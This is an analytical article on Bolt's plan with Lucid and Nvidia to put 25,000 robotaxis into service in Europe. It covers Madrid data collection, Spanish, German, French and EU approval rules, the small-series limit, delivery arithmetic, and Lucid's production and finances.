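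Supervised driving in Madrid would therefore be more useful for finding errors in the simulator than for building a crash-free record. Even a million kilometres without a death would be weak evidence that the cars are safe, because average human drivers would manage it about 99.5% of the time. But that distance could include thousands of encounters with cyclists, and Bolt and Nvidia could compare each one with its simulated version.

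## Where the cars go first, and what permission they need

Bolt plans to start in Madrid in 2027. The Lucid cars will first record real traffic there so that Bolt and Nvidia can develop and test the driving software, and even this needs regulatory approval, Lambert reported. The public won't be able to hail a self-driving Lucid at this stage. Germany will follow once the Madrid phase has succeeded, according to Potter, but neither account gives a date.

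Some Spanish coverage went well beyond what the companies announced for the Lucid cars. The headline of El Español's *Bolt entra en la guerra del taxi autónomo en Madrid* (2026) said Bolt was joining Nvidia and Lucid "para estrenar su servicio en 2027" (to launch its service in 2027). Rueda (2026), in *Robotaxis en Madrid*, likewise expected Bolt to compete with Waymo and Uber in a commercial service planned for that year. But Lambert, Potter and 凤凰网 all describe data collection, and Lucid does not expect its first self-driving Midsize cars before 2028. Economía Digital's *Bolt entra en la batalla de los robotaxis en Madrid* (2026) was more careful and said Bolt's programme would begin in Madrid in 2027, which is true if data collection counts as the beginning.

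Reports also disagree about the next key markets. Lambert names Germany and France, while Potter and 凤凰网 name only Germany. The three most likely worked from different press releases. Lambert quotes Bolt and Lucid executives, which suggests Bolt's release was the source, whereas the other two follow Nvidia's announcement. Bolt should know its plans better than its supplier Nvidia does, so France is probably a real target, but the evidence for Germany is stronger. The reports do not name a city in either country.

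### Bolt's other cities

Bolt's first driverless rides in Spain may well take place in Malaga, without Lucid or Nvidia. Lillo (2026) reported in *Malaga to serve as test ground for first driverless ride-hailing vehicles* that Bolt will bring Pony.ai's seventh-generation driving system to the city in the first quarter of 2027. The companies will begin that quarter by mapping the streets and setting up the operation, then drive with safety operators on board, and only later offer a commercial service without them.

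Bolt also plans a pilot in the Helsinki region in 2027. It could cover the city centre, a corridor to the airport and ring roads in Espoo and Vantaa. Bolt declined to say who would supply the cars and the software (Browning, 2026, *Bolt plans driverless vehicle pilot in Helsinki region for 2027*).

| Place | Car and driving system | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | Stellantis vans, Pony.ai | Year-long trial with safety drivers, since June 2026 |
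| Malaga | Pony.ai system | Mapping, then safety operators, then driverless service; starts early 2027 |
| Madrid | Lucid (model not named), Nvidia | Data collection in 2027 |
| Helsinki region | Not disclosed | Pilot in 2027 |
| Germany | Lucid, Nvidia | After Madrid, no date |
| France | Lucid, Nvidia | Reported by Lambert, no date |

Madrid is a sensible place to start because it is a large ride-hailing market. Bolt's Jevgeni Kabanov also praised the regional government for "pioneering a structured framework for commercial autonomous mobility". Madrid's mostly dry weather makes the first recordings easier but less useful for a German winter. The Helsinki pilot could provide the missing winter recordings only if its cars carry similar sensors and Bolt has the right to share the recordings with Nvidia.

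### The stages of permission

Regulators usually let a robotaxi company advance in stages. At first the software drives while a safety driver sits at the wheel and corrects its mistakes. To get permission to remove the safety driver, the company must show that the car can handle its own failures and that staff can quickly reach a car that gets stuck. Carrying the public adds duties, such as responding to a passenger who feels ill or wants to get out. Charging fares turns the test into a transport business, which normally needs a separate licence.

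A robotaxi company often needs permission from two authorities. In California, for example, the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a car may drive without anyone at the wheel, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. The company can have one permission and wait a long time for the other.

The order can also vary. According to TNW's *Spain gives WeRide and Uber its first permit*, a technology news report, Zagreb's commercial robotaxi service started in April 2026, but fully driverless public rides began only in August. The operators presumably charged passengers for those four months with safety staff still in the cars. This compromise is common because it lets operators test the app, the pick-up points and customers' patience before anyone has to trust the software completely.

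Recording data comes before all of these stages. A road-legal car with extra cameras is, for most purposes, an ordinary car if a person does all the driving, although data-protection law still applies. Bolt's need for approval suggests that it wants to do more than that. The cars may be prototypes or have modifications that need official acceptance, or Bolt may want to run Nvidia's software under a safety driver while it collects data. Running the software would fit Lambert's report that the data will help validate it as well as develop it.

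### What Zagreb proves

Zagreb is the best evidence that a European city can have driverless taxis under today's rules. Croatia is in the EU, so the same EU vehicle law applies there as in Spain, and it did not prevent the Zagreb service. Bolt also knows the technology, because Pony.ai, which supplies the driving system in Zagreb, is its partner in Luxembourg and Malaga.

Pony.ai's service in Croatia is weaker evidence for the Lucid plan. Pony.ai had already run driverless taxis in Chinese cities before it came to Croatia, while Nvidia's software has no comparable record. A small fleet in one city also needs much less legal permission than thousands of cars in several countries. A national authority can watch a few dozen cars closely and stop them all quickly, so it may approve them under test rules or exemptions that it would not extend to a mass-produced car.

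Approvals are coming faster. Euronews' *From Madrid to Zagreb, Europe's autonomous vehicles are multiplying* (2026) described a wave of them across the EU and included the spread of Tesla's FSD system. But the version the Netherlands approved in April, FSD Supervised, is a Level 2 system that a driver must monitor, so Bolt can learn little from that approval about how regulators will treat cars with no driver.

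### Spain: the state approves the test, the region shapes the service

In Spain, the national government regulates automated vehicles under a power granted by a 2021 traffic law, according to *Modificacion Reglamento General Circulacion y Reglamento General Vehiculos conduccion automatizada* (2024), a text on revising the traffic and vehicle regulations. The Directorate General of Traffic (DGT), the national traffic authority, uses this power to authorise tests on open roads.

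The DGT does so through a programme called ES-AV, which it set up in *Instruction VEH 2025/07* (2025). The DGT's guide for applicants, *Guía de documentación para solicitudes de pruebas en Programa ES-AV*, describes several test phases, each with its own conditions, and more than one way for a company to join. A phased programme suits a company like Bolt, because it can start with a modest request and use the results to support a larger one. It also means that permission for the 2027 recordings will not cover anything that follows.

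Spain's regions have a large say in taxi regulation. Ride-hailing cars there normally work under a VTC licence, whose initials stand for a passenger car *with a driver*. A driverless taxi fits badly into that category, so someone has to adapt the licence or create a new one. In Malaga, the ES-AV programme supports the trial, Lillo reported, while the regional government of Andalusia works on the rules for the future service and on who is responsible for what.

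On 10 September, Madrid's regional government promised in a press release headline that the region would be the first in Europe with a service of autonomous cars and taxis (Comunidad de Madrid, 2026), though Zagreb was already ahead of it on any ordinary reading. Rueda reported that the region had authorised an initial deployment of up to 100 test vehicles. But the DGT authorises automated cars on the road, so that figure may be the maximum the region is willing to have in its own pilot, with the DGT still deciding on each company's cars.

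Even with the region's good will, moving from a pilot to a regular service remains the harder problem. Impulso Mobility's *Libro Blanco Impulso 2025* (2025), a Spanish white paper, attributes this difficulty partly to the lack of a national strategy for automated transport and to rules being split among levels of government. Bolt could therefore have to negotiate again with each region, since an arrangement made in Madrid might not apply in Barcelona or Valencia.

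### What WeRide and Uber may do in Madrid

Uber, the Chinese driving-software company WeRide and the fleet operator AVOMO are some way ahead of Bolt in Madrid. On 10 September they announced that the DGT had given them Spain's first national permit for Level 4 passenger vehicles on public roads.

The Spanish permit covers only mapping, checking routes and testing whether the operation is ready (Awan, 2026, *Spain grants first national Level 4 autonomous passenger vehicle permit*). The first phase has 20 cars, each with a specialist on board to supervise it and step in if needed. The cars have a Level 4 driving system, but the companies are at the first stage of permission.

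WeRide and Uber expected to begin commercial operations by the end of 2026, provided they finished their preparations and met further operational and regulatory conditions. When they first announced the project in June, they planned to start with safety operators behind the wheel and let people book through the Uber app, according to TNW's *WeRide and Uber take their robotaxi partnership to Madrid*. They would add hundreds of vehicles as performance allowed before moving to driverless rides, for which they gave no date.

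The permit came only about three months after the announcement, which is encouraging for Bolt because the DGT can evidently process an application reasonably quickly. But WeRide already had a finished vehicle and eight permits from other places, and AVOMO already ran about 400 autonomous cars in Austin and Atlanta. Bolt would be applying with a new car and software that has not yet been used in a public robotaxi service.

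If both timetables hold, people in Madrid will be able to order a supervised WeRide car through Uber while Bolt's Lucids are still collecting data. This may help Bolt, since Uber and WeRide will have to settle the first disputes with the region about licences and pick-up points. But the region could also design its rules around a competitor's service, which would put Bolt at a disadvantage.

### The EU route: type approval

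A test permit covers specific cars for a specific purpose. To register cars in large numbers, a manufacturer needs type approval, a regulator's certificate that covers every car of one design. Once one EU country grants it, the others have to accept it, so Lucid could apply in Germany or the Netherlands and register the cars in Spain.

Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 contains the technical rules for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, vehicles that travel between fixed points on a predefined route, and automated parking. Bolt's taxis would fall into the first group.

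The approval authority examines the manufacturer's analysis of what could go wrong and audits how the company manages safety. Tests on a track and on public roads follow. The manufacturer can also submit simulation results, but it must show that the simulator is credible, which is one reason to compare real drives in Madrid with simulated ones. After approval, the manufacturer must report safety problems that occur in service.

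These rules partly answer who must prove that the finished car is safe, which Lucid and Bolt left open in September. The regulation puts this duty on the manufacturer that applies for approval. For a car that leaves the factory complete, that would normally be Lucid, even though Bolt writes the safety requirements and Nvidia writes the driving software. Lucid would have to understand Nvidia's software well enough to defend it to an authority, and would need a contract that gives it the necessary evidence. It doesn't have to do this for Uber's American fleet, because US manufacturers certify their own cars without an authority approving them first.

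The regulation also suggests how safe is safe enough. As an indicative target for bringing a system to market, it gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per 10 million hours. At an average of 20 km/h, this is one death per 200 million km, or five per billion km, the same as the round figure for human drivers used earlier. A fleet of 25,000 taxis that each run for 4,000 hours a year would therefore meet the target with

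25,000 × 4,000 × 10⁻⁷ = 10 deaths a year.

Ten deaths may be no more than human drivers would cause over the same distance, but cities and newspapers are very unlikely to treat that as a success. Bolt will probably have to do much better than the indicative figure to keep its permissions.

### The limit of 1,500 cars

The often-quoted limit of 1,500 fully automated cars per type per year comes from Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the general law on approving vehicles, not from Regulation 2022/1426. In 2022 the European Commission changed the law's annexes so that manufacturers could get fully automated vehicles approved as small-series vehicles, a category for cars built in low numbers. Annex V limits a small series of passenger cars to 1,500 of one type a year across the EU.

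The limit applies to new cars of each type each year, so a company could accumulate more than 1,500 over time. Two models on the Midsize platform might count as separate types if their body structures differ enough, but the Cosmos and the Earth share so many parts that Lucid could not assume this. Even if they did, the limit would be far too low to build a fleet of 25,000 quickly.

The caution behind the limit is reasonable. If 1,500 taxis only just met the EU's indicative safety target, the expected toll would be about 0.6 deaths a year, so authorities could learn from several years of service without exposing the public to much risk. But the limit also forces a manufacturer to spread the cost of development, approval and special parts over very few cars.

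The Commission may already be phasing out the limit. In March 2025, its action plan for the car industry set out a staged relaxation of the rules, beginning with automated parking and continuing with other uses in 2026. The 1,500 figure describes the 2022 rules, but it may be out of date for 2026 and is a poor guide to 2028, when Lucid might first need an approval.

The other possible change is a UN regulation on automated driving. National experts at the UN agreed on a draft in January 2026 and sent it to their parent body for a vote in June. Like the EU's rules, the draft relies on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring of vehicles in service. The regulation would help Lucid and Nvidia reuse one set of evidence in Europe, Japan and other countries that apply UN rules.

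A UN regulation would cover only the approval of the driving system, while the small-series limit applies to approval of the whole car under EU law. To remove that limit, the Commission would still have to change the annexes to Regulation 2018/858. Test cars do not have to wait for either change, since a country can authorise prototypes on its own roads, as Spain does through ES-AV.

### What EU approval leaves to countries and cities

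Regulation 2022/1426 leaves national governments free to regulate how automated vehicles operate in traffic and in local transport services. It does not require any country to designate an area where they can drive. Lucid could therefore hold an EU approval for a robotaxi even if no city has agreed to let it operate.

| Decision | Spain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on public roads | DGT, through ES-AV | Federal Motor Transport Authority |
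| Safety of the design | EU type approval | EU type approval or national operating permit |
| Where the cars may drive | DGT during tests | Authority of the federal state |
| Carrying paying passengers | Mainly the region | State or local transport authority |

Cities also control many details that affect how useful a taxi is. Madrid's ordinary taxis can use bus lanes and ranks that ride-hailing cars normally cannot, so a robotaxi's legal category could change its journey times. A human driver can wait in a loading bay for thirty seconds and move if asked, but a robotaxi that follows the rules needs a legal place to stop, which Bolt will have to request from the city.

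### Germany

Germany has allowed Level 4 vehicles in regular service since 2021, provided they stay within approved areas. The approval procedure is demanding, but its main advantage for Bolt is that an operator can read in advance what it has to provide.

First, the vehicle needs an operating permit from Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA). To get one, the manufacturer must show, among other things, that the car can obey traffic rules and bring itself to a safe stop without help. An EU type approval should be able to replace much of this step. If Bolt only wants to test, the KBA can issue a separate testing permit, under which a safety driver supervises the car.

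Next, the company that runs the cars applies to the federal state's authority for approval of the operating area. The authority consults the towns affected and considers whether the roads suit the car's abilities. It could approve central Hamburg but exclude a tunnel, for example, or add conditions about particular streets. Bolt would have to repeat this in every state where it wanted to work. The company needs both approvals before it can register the cars for driverless service.

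The law also requires technical supervision. A qualified person has to be available to switch off the driving system or approve a manoeuvre, but does not have to watch each car constantly. Suppose a taxi stops behind a delivery van on a street with a solid centre line. It cannot pass the van without breaking a traffic rule, so it alerts the control room and proposes a path around the van. The supervisor checks the information from the car and approves or refuses the path. The car still does the driving, and must abandon the manoeuvre if it would be dangerous.

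How many supervisors Bolt needs will depend mostly on how often the cars need help. If each car needed two minutes of help every four hours, one person could in theory handle 120 cars. In practice, each person would have to handle far fewer, because many cars need help at once when a parade or a burst water main blocks several streets.

Bolt wants to own and run the fleet, which would make it the cars' keeper under German law. The keeper has to arrange technical supervision, check the cars each day before they go out and give each one a full inspection every 90 days. A fleet of 500 cars in a city would need 500 daily checks and about six full inspections a day. Bolt would have to build depots and hire technicians before it could carry passengers.

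It would also need a licence under the Passenger Transport Act, which applies to taxis and hire cars whether or not they have a driver. The local authority could restrict the service or attach conditions to protect public transport. Licensing may be the slower part of the process in cities where the taxi trade is well organised.

### France

If Bolt does go to France, the authorities will assess the whole transport system, not just the car. This includes the vehicles, any roadside equipment, the staff who can intervene remotely and the written operating procedures. French rules have allowed automated passenger transport on predefined routes or in predefined zones since 2022.

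Before the service can open, the company has to demonstrate safety, first for the system's general design and then for the particular route or zone. Officially accredited independent assessors review the evidence. An EU type approval would cover the car, but Bolt would still have to show that the car, its control room and its procedures work together on the streets the service would use.

The French approach suits shuttle buses, because a town can define a route and study every stop. It is more awkward for a taxi service that wants to add a few districts every month, since each substantial extension may need new evidence. But it directly covers the connections between different companies' work, which are a weak point of Bolt's plan.

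## The schedule and the arithmetic of 25,000 cars

Lucid and Bolt have not said when the first passenger will ride in one of the cars or when Bolt will have all 25,000, and they have not published intermediate targets. Bolt's only long-term date is 2035, by which it wants 100,000 self-driving vehicles from all its suppliers on its platform. Lambert reported that Bolt calls the Lucid cars "a major step" towards that goal. The calculations below assume that Bolt will have all 25,000 by the end of 2035, though it has not promised this.

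### The published dates

Most of the dates come from Lucid. The newest are from its third-quarter results of 9 November, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lucid Group Q3 2026* (2026) summarised. These dates are for the Midsize car, not Bolt's taxis.

| When | What | Condition or doubt |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Lucid begins to increase deliveries of Gravity robotaxis to Uber | Uber and Nuro were still testing the cars in August |
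| Early 2027 | Lucid opens its Saudi factory, AMP-2 | |
| First quarter of 2027 | Lucid announces production and launch dates for the Midsize car | |
| 2027 | Bolt's Lucids record data in Madrid | Needs approval; no passengers at first |
| Second half of 2027 | Lucid starts Midsize production | Lucid has already postponed it once |
| Fourth quarter of 2027 | Lucid's current funding runs out | Lucid's own estimate |
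| 2028 at the earliest | First self-driving Midsize cars | A remark by Napoli |
| 2029 | Level 4 in Lucid's private cars | Dates from March, before the Cosmos delay |
| 2035 | 100,000 self-driving vehicles on Bolt's platform | Includes other suppliers |
| No date | Bolt's first order, passenger service, Germany, France, the 25,000th car | |

Reports differ on what Napoli said about 2028. According to Cailian Press, he said that Lucid plans to release its first self-driving cars on the Midsize platform in 2028 at the earliest. The Serbian article *Bolt i Lucid spremaju 25.000 robotaksija za Evropu* (2026) reports that he said the first Bolt robotaxis could start in 2028. The difference matters to Bolt because Uber is also due to receive Midsize cars and could get the first self-driving ones before Bolt does. Cailian Press does not name the interview, so it is hard to tell which version is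 closer to his words.

Lucid's work for Uber suggests how long the job might take. The companies announced their plan in July 2025, and deliveries of the car, which Lucid was already making, should start to increase 18 months later, in January 2027. If Lucid also needed 18 months after starting Midsize production, Bolt's cars would arrive in the first half of 2029. Developing the taxi alongside the consumer car could save some of that time. But Napoli told investors in August that Lucid would launch the Midsize car only when it had met every quality requirement, WardsAuto reported. That rule is sensible given Lucid's past quality problems, though it makes another delay more likely.

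### How many cars a year

If Lucid delivered the cars evenly from the start of 2028 to the end of 2035, it would deliver

25,000 ÷ 8 = 3,125 cars a year.

Deliveries would probably start much more slowly, because Bolt has to test the first cars and get permission before it can use many of them. The table shows an invented example of a slow start.

| Year | Even rate | Slow start | Slow start, running total |
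|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 3,125 | 100 | 100 |
| 2029 | 3,125 | 500 | 600 |
| 2030 | 3,125 | 1,500 | 2,100 |
| 2031 | 3,125 | 3,000 | 5,100 |
| 2032 | 3,125 | 4,500 | 9,600 |
| 2033 | 3,125 | 5,000 | 14,600 |
| 2034 | 3,125 | 5,200 | 19,800 |
| 2035 | 3,125 | 5,200 | 25,000 |

Taxis also wear out, and a car driven 80,000 km a year reaches 400,000 km after five years. If Bolt retired its cars at that point, deliveries of 3,125 a year would never put more than 15,625 on the road at once. With the slow start, about 22,900 would be in service at the end of 2035, because more of the cars would be new. To keep 25,000 on the road, Bolt would have to buy 5,000 a year for as long as the service ran. Bolt's aim to "deploy" at least 25,000 could mean the total it buys or the number in service at one time, which would be considerably harder to achieve.

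### What the EU limit would do

If the EU's small-series limit of 1,500 cars of one type a year still applied, a single type would take

25,000 ÷ 1,500 = 16.7 years.

If deliveries began in January 2028, they would end in 2044. If each car lasted five years, Bolt would never have more than 7,500 in service at once.

The table shows some ways around the limit. The figure of 500 cars a year under each national approval is invented, and cars approved this way could operate only in the country that approved them.

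| Assumption | Cars a year | Time to deliver 25,000 | Most in service at once by the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One type | 1,500 | 16.7 years | 7,500 |
| One type, plus 500 cars in each of two countries under national approvals | 2,500 | 10 years | 12,500 |
| Two types | 3,000 | 8.3 years | 15,000 |
| Three types | 4,500 | 5.6 years | 22,500 |
| One type, and no limit from 2030 | 1,500, then 3,667 | 8 years | About 18,300 |

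If the authorities accepted two Midsize models as separate types, Bolt could reach 24,000 deliveries by the end of 2035, just short of the target.

Bolt can still reach 25,000 cars if the EU takes a few years to lift the limit. If the limit ended in 2032, Lucid would have to deliver 4,750 cars a year from then on, which is less than the peak in the slow-start example. If it ended in 2034, Lucid would have to deliver 8,000 a year. Bolt could also use some of the cars in Britain, where the EU limit does not apply, though Lucid would have to make a right-hand-drive version.

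Any Midsize robotaxis that Uber brought to Europe might count towards the same 1,500 as Bolt's cars, though a Gravity would be a separate type. Winterhoff said that Europe was "high on the list" for expanding Uber's Lucid fleet, according to Stocktwits' *Lucid Eyes Rolling Out Gravity SUVs As Robotaxis On Uber In Europe*.

### Can Lucid build them?

Lucid has enough factory space, and its recent output is low mainly because it has not been selling enough cars. The figures below come from its quarterly reports and, for 2025, exclude cars sent to Saudi Arabia for final assembly.

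| Period | Built | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| January to September 2025 | 9,966 | 10,496 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 3,891 | 4,078 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 4,774 | 3,953 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 2,954 | 3,806 |

Lucid reported on the first nine months of 2025 in October of that year (Lucid, 2025). After those nine months, it expected to build about 18,000 cars in the full year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Lucid Says Next-Gen EVs To Be Cheaper To Build*. It then cut production in 2026 to reduce its stock of unsold cars. Dnistran (2026), in *Lucid Production Plunges As The EV Maker Tries To Clear Inventory*, attributed most of the third-quarter fall in production to the Arizona factory losing one of its two shifts. The factory can build 90,000 cars a year, and Lucid was using about 13% of that capacity.

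At the third-quarter rate, Lucid would build about 11,800 cars a year. Bolt's average of 3,125 cars a year is 26% of that, and the slow-start peak of 5,200 is 44%. Those shares are large for one customer but possible, especially if the Midsize car sells well and total output rises.

Uber's order is larger and comes first. Uber has committed to at least 35,000 Lucids over six years, Stocktwits reported, or about 5,800 a year if Lucid delivers them evenly. In the years when the two programmes overlap, Lucid would have to build about 9,000 robotaxis a year, roughly three quarters of the number of cars it now builds annually.

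Building the cars in different factories might make this easier. Uber's cars will come from Casa Grande in Arizona, according to the Arizona Technology Council's *Lucid Names New CEO, Expands Uber Deal*, while Midsize production is due to start in Saudi Arabia. But Uber's order also includes Midsize cars, so Lucid will need either a second Midsize line in Arizona or a way to install Nuro's equipment in cars from the Saudi factory. In the second case, Uber and Bolt would compete for cars from the same new line.

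Lucid also has trouble keeping track of the cars it has already made. The company gave this as its excuse for a disappointing third quarter (Dent, 2026, *Lucid CEO says the company didn't know where its own cars were*). The problem should be fixable, but Bolt will need a supplier that can get the right cars to the right depot on time.

### Lucid's finances

Lucid needs more money before it can deliver Bolt's first car. It estimates that its current funding will last into the fourth quarter of 2027, and the earliest date Napoli gives for self-driving Midsize cars is 2028.

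The funding comes mainly from Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, which owns roughly 60% of Lucid, according to GDN Online. The fund has given Lucid a loan that the company can draw in instalments. Lucid's *Form 8-K* (2026) shows that the company drew $500 million in April, $800 million in July and another $400 million in August, which left about $800 million undrawn. In November the fund added $1.75 billion to the loan, which raised Lucid's liquidity (its cash and available borrowing) to $3.75 billion.

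Without the increase, liquidity would have been $2 billion at the end of September, compared with $3 billion at the end of June, so Lucid used about $1 billion in three months. At that rate, $3.75 billion would run out in early September 2027, slightly before Lucid's own estimate, so the company is probably counting on further savings. Those savings are plausible, since Lucid (2026) reported that it consumed 30% less cash in the third quarter than in the second, but starting production of a new car is expensive.

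Much of the $1.4 billion cash plan that Lucid announced in August consists of savings it cannot easily repeat. It planned to cut inventory by up to $800 million, through a one-time sale of surplus cars, and capital spending by $500 million, CBT News reported. It also planned to cut operating costs by about $200 million. Lucid cut 12% of its workforce in February and announced in June that it would lay off another 18%, a move it expects will save $158 million a year.

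Even so, the company is losing money quickly. In the second quarter it had revenue of $405 million and an adjusted loss of $901 million before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Revenue fell to $350 million in the third quarter. Shareholders' equity was minus $2.1 billion, so on paper nothing would be left for ordinary shareholders after all prior claims were paid.

These figures help explain why investors took July's bankruptcy reports seriously. Woodard (2026), in *Lucid Motors Definitely Isn't Trying To Decide Between Bankruptcy Or A Buyout*, mocked Lucid's denial and its explanation that it had hired AlixPartners to "improve operations". The Saudi fund's larger loan makes an early bankruptcy less likely but doesn't show whether Lucid considered one in July.

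The fund has repeatedly pushed back the date when Lucid would run out of money. In September 2025 Winterhoff said the company's money would last until the second half of 2026, according to Bloomberg's *EV Maker Lucid Says It Will Need to Raise More Funds* (2025). A few weeks later, a larger loan facility extended that to the first half of 2027. The fund will probably provide more money, since it has already lent so much and Saudi Arabia wants the new factory to succeed. But Bolt's plan then depends on a decision in Riyadh that Bolt has little power to influence.

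Bolt's order would not rescue Lucid by itself. At $50,000 each, 3,125 cars a year would bring in $156 million, or about 11% of Lucid's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Lucid loses money on the cars it sells today, and the order would add to its losses unless it could build the cars for less than Bolt paid.

### What the fleet would cost, and who could pay

At $50,000 a car, the ceiling Lucid has set for the basic consumer version, the fleet would cost

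25,000 × $50,000 = $1.25 billion.

The price per car is unknown. If each car cost $75,000, a reasonable figure chosen only for illustration, the 25,000 cars would cost about $1.9 billion. Every $10,000 of extra robotaxi equipment per car would add $250 million, though Bolt might get a bulk discount. The EU's usual 10% duty on imported cars could add nearly $190 million, and Bolt would also have to pay for depots and chargers.

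Bolt could spread the spending over several years. In the slow-start example, it would spend $7.5 million on cars in 2028 and $37.5 million in 2029, rising to $390 million a year by 2034. Bolt could pay for the first few hundred cars itself, then use their track record to borrow for the rest.

Suppose it borrowed the full $75,000 for each car at 8% interest and repaid it over five years. The yearly payment would be

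$75,000 × 0.08 ÷ (1 − 1.08⁻⁵) ≈ $18,800.

This would come to about $2.60 a trip if the car made 20 paid trips a day, and over $5 if it made only 10. Electricity, cleaning, insurance, remote staff and any fee to Nvidia would be extra. The cost per trip looks manageable in a busy city, since Bolt would no longer have to pay a driver, but there is much less room for error in a small city or a restricted service area.

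A lender would also want to know what the car would be worth if the robotaxi service failed. A Cosmos with a steering wheel could be sold as an ordinary used car, but a Lunar without one would be worth little to anyone except another robotaxi company. Lucid's finances matter too, because a used car loses value if its maker stops supplying parts and software updates. Banks may therefore charge Bolt more to borrow against Lucids than against cars from a financially stronger manufacturer.

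Alternatively, a leasing company could own the cars and rent them to Bolt by the month or the kilometre. In 2025 Winterhoff described plans for Lucid itself to own self-driving cars and rent them out for use with Uber. But Lucid would have to pay for the cars up front and wait years to recover the money, which it can hardly afford. The Saudi fund could finance such an arrangement if it wanted to keep the new factory busy, though neither the fund nor Bolt has announced one.

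### Why announce the cars so early?

A sceptic would say that Lucid needed good news, because the announcement came two months after the bankruptcy reports and six weeks after the Cosmos delay. Any boost to its share price was brief. The shares rose 10.5% on 22 October, the day after Bolt chose Nvidia's software, but on 30 October they fell to $3.02, their lowest price in a year, according to 24/7 Wall St.

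Napoli said that moving quickly gave Lucid's board and investors more confidence in the company's direction, and that the deal would help increase output at the Saudi factory. A new factory has large fixed costs, so even a tentative customer for thousands of cars helps Lucid plan production. A parts supplier may also offer a lower price for backup brakes if it expects to sell 25,000 sets instead of 500.

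Bolt has its own reasons to hurry. Waymo is testing cars in Munich and plans to launch in Germany in late 2027, according to the Reuters story in Claims Journal, while Bolt has no date for Germany. A public plan may help persuade cities to consider Bolt when they write their rules, and may discourage investors from assuming that Uber and Waymo will take the market.

These are good reasons to start developing the car now, but they do not make 25,000 a reliable forecast. Bolt could have announced the same project with an initial order for 500 cars and an option on the rest. Announcing 25,000 attracts more attention and, without an order, commits Bolt to very little.

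### Bolt's other routes to 100,000

Even if Lucid delivers every car, Bolt will need another 75,000 vehicles to reach its 2035 goal. Its main alternatives to Lucid so far are its partnerships with Stellantis and Pony.ai.

Browning reported that Bolt and Stellantis planned to start trials of Level 4 vehicles in 2026. The Luxembourg programme followed in June. Stellantis already builds far more cars and vans in Europe than Lucid builds cars worldwide, so it should be able to supply tens of thousands of vehicles more easily. A van also suits groups and passengers with a lot of luggage.

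Pony.ai supplies driving software that already works without a driver in Zagreb. Neither partnership has announced a fleet close to the size of Lucid's, but both could give Bolt experience running robotaxis before the first Lucid is ready.

Using several suppliers also helps with the EU limit, since each type of car has its own allowance. To reach 100,000 vehicles between 2028 and 2035, Bolt would have to add an average of 12,500 a year. At 1,500 a year for each type, it would need at least nine types, even if no cars wore out. The goal is realistic only if the EU lifts the limit or many of the vehicles are not subject to it.

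Bolt wants 100,000 vehicles "on its platform", which could include cars that other companies own and offer through Bolt's app. Buying all 100,000 at $75,000 each would cost $7.5 billion, so Bolt will probably want partners to own a large share. It could also use vehicles from Stellantis or another manufacturer if Lucid's are late, and could reach 100,000 without any cars from Lucid.
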